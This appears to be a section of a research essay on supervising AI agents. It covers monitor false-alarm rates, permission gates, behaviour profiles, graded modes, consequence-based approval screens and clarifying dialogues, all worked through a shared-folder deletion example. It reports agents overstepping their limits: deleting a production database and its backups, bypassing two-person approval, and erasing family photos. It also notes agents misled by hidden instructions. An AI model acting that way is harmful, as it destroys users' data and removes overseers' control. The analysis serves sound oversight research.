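Serious misbehaviour seems to occur in far fewer than 1% of tasks. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, the monitor gave Astra 34 flags at severity level 3 or above, where level 3 covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. If all 34 were genuine and there were no other cases, the detector described above would catch about 31 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Level 4, the highest, is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says that apart from synthetic tests of the monitor, every level 4 flag so far has been a false positive. Milder problems are common enough to detect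 more reliably, but Astra received a flag at level 1 or 2 in 13.6% of tasks, and a supervisor would soon start to ignore a warning that appeared in one task out of seven.

If a regime persists, the detector can take more than one reading. Two alarms in a row are correct 77% of the time if the regime lasts through both steps and the detector's errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because an agent's context at each step contains nearly everything from the step before, so whatever caused the first error is likely to still be there. If the errors always repeat, the second reading adds no information, and two alarms are correct 15% of the time, the same as one.

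An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be worth having. If a review takes 5 minutes and corner-cutting takes 100 minutes to repair, as in the earlier example of an unwanted deletion, a review is worthwhile when the chance of corner-cutting is above 5%. That chance is about 15% when the alarm goes off and only about 0.1% when it doesn't. The 585 reviews would take about 49 hours and could save up to 150 hours of repairs.

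That calculation assumes that the supervisor reviews the 585th alarm as carefully as the first, even though 11 of every 13 are false. People may not be able to do this, since Anthropic's paid testers got worse at stopping dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A pilot can treat a mode label as a fact about the aircraft, but a supervisor who treated this lamp the same way would usually be wrong to believe that the agent was cutting corners. A supervisor who had learned to ignore the lamp would miss the 90 alarms that were real.

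## What could replace the concept of a mode

A supervisor who can't rely on an indicator light to show when an agent is cutting corners still has to decide whether to leave the agent alone. A mode would help in four ways, as the cruise control in Degani's example did for anyone who knew it was engaged. The cruise control let a driver predict that the car would hold 40 on the exit ramp. It also set a minimum speed, explained the jolt, and gave people a shared name for the situation, so a passenger could have asked whether the cruise control was on.

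At least five other ideas could replace the concept of a mode in some of its four jobs. Most of the sources for these ideas are not about mode confusion, so any judgment of how well the ideas would do those jobs is an inference.

One example illustrates all five possible replacements. Five colleagues share a folder of 600 files. One of them asks an agent to tidy it and get rid of what nobody needs, then does other work for an hour. Over 300 steps, the agent renames files, sorts them into subfolders, moves 60 into a subfolder called "Old", and deletes "Old". Twelve of those 60 files may belong to somebody else, but nothing in the folder records who owns them.

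The numbers are made up, but the situation is realistic. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

### Limits that software enforces

One option is to use "mode" only for permissions, such as "no deletions", and not for behaviour, such as being careful. In the example, the operating system could let the agent read, rename and move files but block it from deleting or overwriting them. Overwriting matters because moving a file can destroy an existing one with the same name.

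The supervisor would know that all 600 files will still exist at the end of the hour, whatever the agent concludes about their owners, but not where each file will be. If the agent moves a colleague's contract into "Old" ten minutes before a meeting, the colleague may not find it in time. The limit takes a few minutes to set up and needs no attention during the hour, but somebody has to go through "Old" afterwards.

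As with plan mode, telling the agent not to delete anything would not reliably stop it. Even an enforced limit can allow more than the user thinks. In one of the 695 publicly reported incidents that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a coding agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing domain names. The token also allowed it to delete data, and the agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

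"Delete nothing" is easy to enforce, but "delete nothing that belongs to someone else" requires information about ownership. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a gate for the harder kind of rule. It records what an agent does and which earlier files each new file came from. Before an important action, it checks the likely effect against the user's rules and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown.

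They tested it with two small open models on office tasks that contained hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent. Without the gate, the two agents took forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the gate blocked everything the monitor judged forbidden or unknown, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. On ordinary tasks, successful runs fell only from 104 to 100 of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

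However, when the monitor's record of events was incomplete, blocking the unknown actions reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to 76.7%. The shared folder resembles this case, because no record exists that would settle the question. A strict gate would leave all twelve files in place, including any that are rubbish.

### Measured rates of harmful acts

A behaviour profile would replace "this agent is careful" with a number for each class of context. For an agent $m$ and a class of context $c$, such as tidying a folder with unclear ownership, the number is

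$$r_{m,c} = \frac{\text{runs in class } c \text{ in which } m \text{ commits the act}}{\text{all runs of } m \text{ in class } c}.$$

In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) calculates something similar for answer quality. The data come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick a winner or declare a tie. Gu sorted the prompts into 30 types by meaning and calculated how often each model won on each type. Knowing the type of prompt made the winner easier to predict, so a single overall ranking leaves out useful information. But these win rates don't measure how often a model deletes other people's files.

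Rare acts take many runs to measure. If an agent does no harm in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about $3/n$, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm:

$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%.$$

300 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Testing 30 classes of context this way would take 9,000 runs, which a developer would have to repeat for each new version of the model or the harness. A profile of the model alone wouldn't be enough, because in Chen's experiment the same agent broke rules at very different rates depending on which model had written its summary.

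Incident reports are useful for deciding which acts to measure, but they can't replace these runs. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect which failures became public, and nobody knows how many similar jobs went well.

Suppose the profile gives a 3% chance that the agent will wrongly delete any one file of doubtful ownership. If it decides about each of the twelve files independently, the chance of losing at least one is

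$$1 - 0.97^{12} \approx 31\%.$$

If a single misreading of the request affects all twelve files, there is a 3% chance of losing all of them and a 97% chance of losing none. The average loss is 0.36 files either way. A supervisor who could tolerate losing one file but not twelve would need to know which case is closer to the truth, so the profile should report how harmful acts cluster within a run as well as how often they happen.

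The supervisor can read the profile in a minute before the job starts and use the odds it gives to decide whether to set a limit. The supervisor still can't predict from it which file will disappear or in which run, and the profile doesn't explain a deletion afterwards. Its classes give people shared names, but someone has to choose the classes, and the tolerance problem means the agent's behaviour won't determine where one class ends.

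### Being in several modes to different degrees

Beggs and Tucker (2022), in *The dynamics of belief*, keep the word "mode" but let modes overlap. They treat a mode as a component of a system that has its own objectives, data and algorithms and applies in a set of states. Where two of these sets overlap, the system is in a joint mode, and two weights express how relevant each basic mode is.

More formally, let $U_\alpha$ be the set of states in which mode $\alpha$ applies. Every state $s$ has a weight $\phi_\alpha(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each mode, such that

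$$\phi_\alpha(s) = 0 \ \text{ outside } U_\alpha, \qquad \sum_\alpha \phi_\alpha(s) = 1.$$

The weights can be pictured geometrically. Two modes are the ends of a line, three are the corners of a triangle, and four are the corners of a tetrahedron. The system's current state is a point in the shape. The pair's earlier paper, *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021), illustrates this with a square that has a quarter-disc around each corner, one for each mode. A state in two of the quarter-discs becomes a point on the line between those two modes. In *On human-centred security* (2024), the point's position also indicates which mode is likely to come next.

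For the shared folder, the basic modes could be "sorting" and "checking ownership". Let $x$ be the share of the last 20 files that might belong to someone else. We could say that sorting applies when $x$ is below 60% and checking applies when it is above 20%. Between those limits, the weight for checking could be

$$\phi_{\text{check}} = \frac{x - 0.2}{0.4}.$$

If 6 of the last 20 files are doubtful, $x$ is 30%, and the weights are 0.25 for checking and 0.75 for sorting. A display would show a dot a quarter of the way along a line, and could warn the supervisor when the dot reaches the middle, which happens when 8 of the last 20 files are doubtful.

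Beggs and Tucker use thresholds like this to trigger changes of mode, and the thresholds can depend on circumstances. In their hospital example, staff might admit a patient when the weight for "admit" reaches 0.8 on a quiet day but wait for 0.95 on a busy one. In another example, an offender moves between jail and probation according to a score for good behaviour. Like the thermostat, this model has two thresholds, so an offender close to one doesn't change status every day.

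Graded membership avoids the tolerance problem, since a context that resembles two groups can belong partly to each, but it makes the list of modes longer. If every combination is possible, $n$ basic modes give $2^n - 1$ modes in total. Beggs and Tucker count 15 in an emergency-services example with four basic modes, which can be drawn as a tetrahedron. Examples with more basic modes are hard to draw.

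A more serious difficulty is obtaining the weights. Beggs and Tucker's picture is reliable because the system makes its decisions using the same numbers that the display shows. An agent built on a language model has no such numbers for "sorting" and "checking", so someone would have to estimate them with a detector, which could be wrong. Beggs and Tucker note that a neural-network classifier's output can serve as a point in one of their shapes, but this only provides a way to draw the estimate.

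Their display can also hide what an observer doesn't know. They measure belief by the amount of evidence for a statement. Someone who knows only that a car has a single colour should fully believe that it is "blue or not blue", but give zero belief to "blue" and zero to "not blue" because there is no evidence for either. Similarly, a file with no recorded owner belongs either to the supervisor or to somebody else, but there is no evidence for either.

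The dot's position depends on plausibility, which is the total belief minus the belief in the alternatives. For the unlabelled file, both possibilities have a plausibility of 1, so the dot goes in the middle. If half the evidence pointed to the supervisor and half to a colleague, both plausibilities would be 0.5, and the dot would again go in the middle. Beggs and Tucker also display the total belief, but that is 1 in both cases, so the supervisor couldn't tell whether the agent had found no evidence or conflicting evidence. The difference matters because opening the file might settle the matter if nobody had looked, while conflicting evidence would be a reason to ask the colleague.

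With this substitute, the supervisor has to pay attention throughout the job. Checking the dot every five minutes means twelve interruptions an hour, unless the supervisor trusts the warning. The agent could still delete a colleague's file while the dot is close to "sorting", because the dot describes the situation without controlling the agent.

### Approving the consequences of a whole job

The deletion of "Old" shows that approving one step at a time can miss the harm that the steps do together. Moving a file into a subfolder looks harmless, and so does deleting a subfolder that the agent made itself. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which a permitted step completes a workflow that the user has forbidden. In their example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw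 invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

They designed an approval screen to make such cases visible. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action that will run. It also gives a single statement of what the action would do in light of the relevant history, and links that statement to the recorded events behind it. In the folder example, the statement might be that the agent is about to permanently delete 60 files, 12 of which came from subfolders that other people have edited. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to decide whether it is one.

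Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to judge twelve requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| Interface | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
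| Details, user's rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less clear whether organising it by consequence helps. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that it reduced approvals of forbidden requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With each interface, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

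Volunteers with the consequence screen were about five seconds faster than those with the log, but took twice as long as those with a short description. In the folder example, approving every step would therefore take too long. At 33 seconds each, 300 approvals would take 2 hours and 46 minutes for a job that takes the agent one hour. Even with the short descriptions, they would take 81 minutes, and people who used those descriptions approved more than half of the forbidden requests. A single decision about deleting "Old" would take less than a minute, and separate decisions about the twelve doubtful files would take about seven minutes.

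These times and error rates come from people who saw a forbidden request every other time. Someone who sees one in several hundred requests would probably read less carefully, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk then.

An approval step can also fail without anyone misreading it. Wang and colleagues give the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which inherited an engineer's access and so bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

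Even a careful reviewer with a correct statement could be surprised by effects outside the agent's record. One of the 60 files might feed a colleague's monthly report, which would stop working. The monitor has a record of which files the agent derived from others, but not of which files other people's software reads.

### Talking about goals, plans and limits

The supervisor and the agent could also settle the question of the twelve files by discussing it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems that people and agents have to solve to reach common ground, meaning a shared understanding of the goal and of how the agent will pursue it. The user has to convey the goal, their preferences, and what the agent should do differently next time. The agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side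 effects it has caused, and whether it has achieved the goal. The other four affect communication in both directions and include how much detail to give and how to help the user verify the agent's reports.

One example from Bansal and colleagues is close to the shared folder. An agent that manages storage deletes files nobody has opened for a while, including project documents that the user had meant to review. They conclude that the agent should have asked before doing something irreversible. But in another example, an agent that runs a social media account reports every draft and every schedule change. The user overlooks one notice among dozens, and a post goes out during a sensitive industry event.

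They suggest that an agent could estimate which steps would surprise the user and explain only those in detail. This would address mode confusion by having the agent track what the user expects, instead of relying on the user to track the agent. The suggestion is untested, and the whole list is based on earlier research and experience building agents, not on an experiment with users.

In the folder example, the agent could first report that it plans to delete duplicates and files that nobody has opened for two years, and that it can't tell who owns twelve of them. The supervisor would tell it to leave those twelve alone. The exchange might take two minutes, and it would also clarify what "get rid of what nobody needs" means. Wang and colleagues describe a real misunderstanding of this kind, in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about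 $31.

Gu proposes a more formal version of this opening exchange. The system first shows the user how it has classified the request by task type, and the user can correct the classification. It then picks the model with the best win rate on that type and shows the reason for its choice. If people often declared ties on tasks of that type, the system adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model that checks the work.

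A high tie rate is a doubtful warning sign, because people may also declare a tie when both answers are good. Gu accepts that the tie rate doesn't measure how hard a task is, and uses it as a sign of disagreement or ambiguity. The data cover only single prompts, and Gu doesn't report a test with users, so it is unknown whether these cues would help someone supervise an hour of work.

The main weakness of any such exchange is that the agent may not follow the plan it states. Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, and compaction could remove the supervisor's answer from the context. The agent might then delete one of the files the supervisor had told it to leave. The harness could prevent this by enforcing the answer as a rule for those twelve files.

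### How the substitutes compare

| Substitute | Predicts | Limits | Explains | Gives a shared name | When it needs attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | What can't happen | Yes | Only refusals | For permissions | Before the job |
| Behaviour profiles | How often, but not when | No | No | For classes of context | Before the job |
| Graded membership | If the weights are accurate | Only if a threshold triggers a control | Partly | For the basic modes | Throughout |
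| Approval of consequences | The effect of the next action | Yes, if the reviewer refuses | Yes, from the record | No | At each request |
| Explicit exchange | What the agent says it will do | No | Yes, but unverified | For this job | Before the job and at each question |

None of the five does every job, but several work well together. For the shared folder, the agent could ask about ownership at the start while the operating system blocks all deletions. At the end, the supervisor could approve deleting "Old" after reading a statement of the consequences. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which software handles the cases it can decide and sends the unknown ones to a person, stating what evidence is missing. If the supervisor reviewed each of the twelve doubtful files at the end, the total time would be about nine minutes, with two for the opening exchange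 and seven for the files.

This arrangement doesn't require anyone to know whether the agent is in a careful or a careless regime, but it protects only against harms that somebody has anticipated. A rule about deletion won't stop the agent from writing an index of the folder that quotes a colleague's confidential salary file. If "careless" were an accurate description of the agent, it would have given the supervisor reason to expect harms that nobody had listed.

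### The case for keeping the word

Someone who wants to keep the word "mode" could object that people don't think in rates, weights and file histories. They need a few categories they can remember and mention to a colleague, and a rough category that people use may protect them better than an accurate profile they don't read.

Some evidence suggests that people can work with two. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) starts from two common arrangements. In guidance, the AI makes suggestions and the person decides, while in delegation the AI acts by itself within limits the person sets. To study how people switch between levels of control, the researchers used a form of chess in which each move has two parts. In "brain" mode, the participant chose a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI moved it. In "hand" mode, the AI chose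 the type and the participant made the move.

Eight members of a chess club each played a full game and could change mode every turn. The researchers excluded turns where the choice hardly mattered, which left 381 choices, split almost equally between the modes. The players changed mode in 133 of these (35%). In interviews, they said they used hand mode when they faced too many options, and brain mode when they wanted a particular piece to move or were trying to avoid a blunder. They apparently understood what each mode was for and chose accordingly.

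Switching modes may have made players' moves worse. Moves after a switch lost an average of 0.43 pawns by a chess program's evaluation, compared with 0.33 when the player stayed in the same mode. Nargund and colleagues suggest that choosing a mode takes mental effort on top of thinking about the board. But the players also switched more often in critical positions, where good moves may be harder to find, so harder positions could explain some or all of the difference.

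The researchers also trained a model to predict switches from signals such as gaze and facial expression, so an interface could offer a change of mode at the right moment. Its best accuracy was 64.7%. In the games used for this test, players kept the same mode in 233 of 361 choices, so always predicting "no switch" would have been right about 65% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model predicted every second instead of once per turn, but interfaces probably can't rely on the model yet.

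This study supports the claim that people can use two modes, but both modes describe what the person controls. The player chose the mode in the software, so nobody had to infer it from the AI's behaviour. Knowing the mode with certainty did not make the AI's choices feel familiar. On average, players rated how well its moves aligned with their own thinking at 3.0 out of 6.

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into a similar pair of categories, based on whether the person took part at each step or the agent took the lead. Two researchers who coded the same 139 incidents agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.95 where 1 is complete agreement. That is a good argument for keeping the word "mode", since a supervisor could probably apply such categories just as easily. But all twelve kinds of failure that the researchers identified occurred in both categories, though often in different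 forms. If the colleague with the shared folder knows that the agent is in a delegation mode, they have a reason to ask about the twelve files first, because they know the agent will decide about them by itself, but they still don't know what it will decide.
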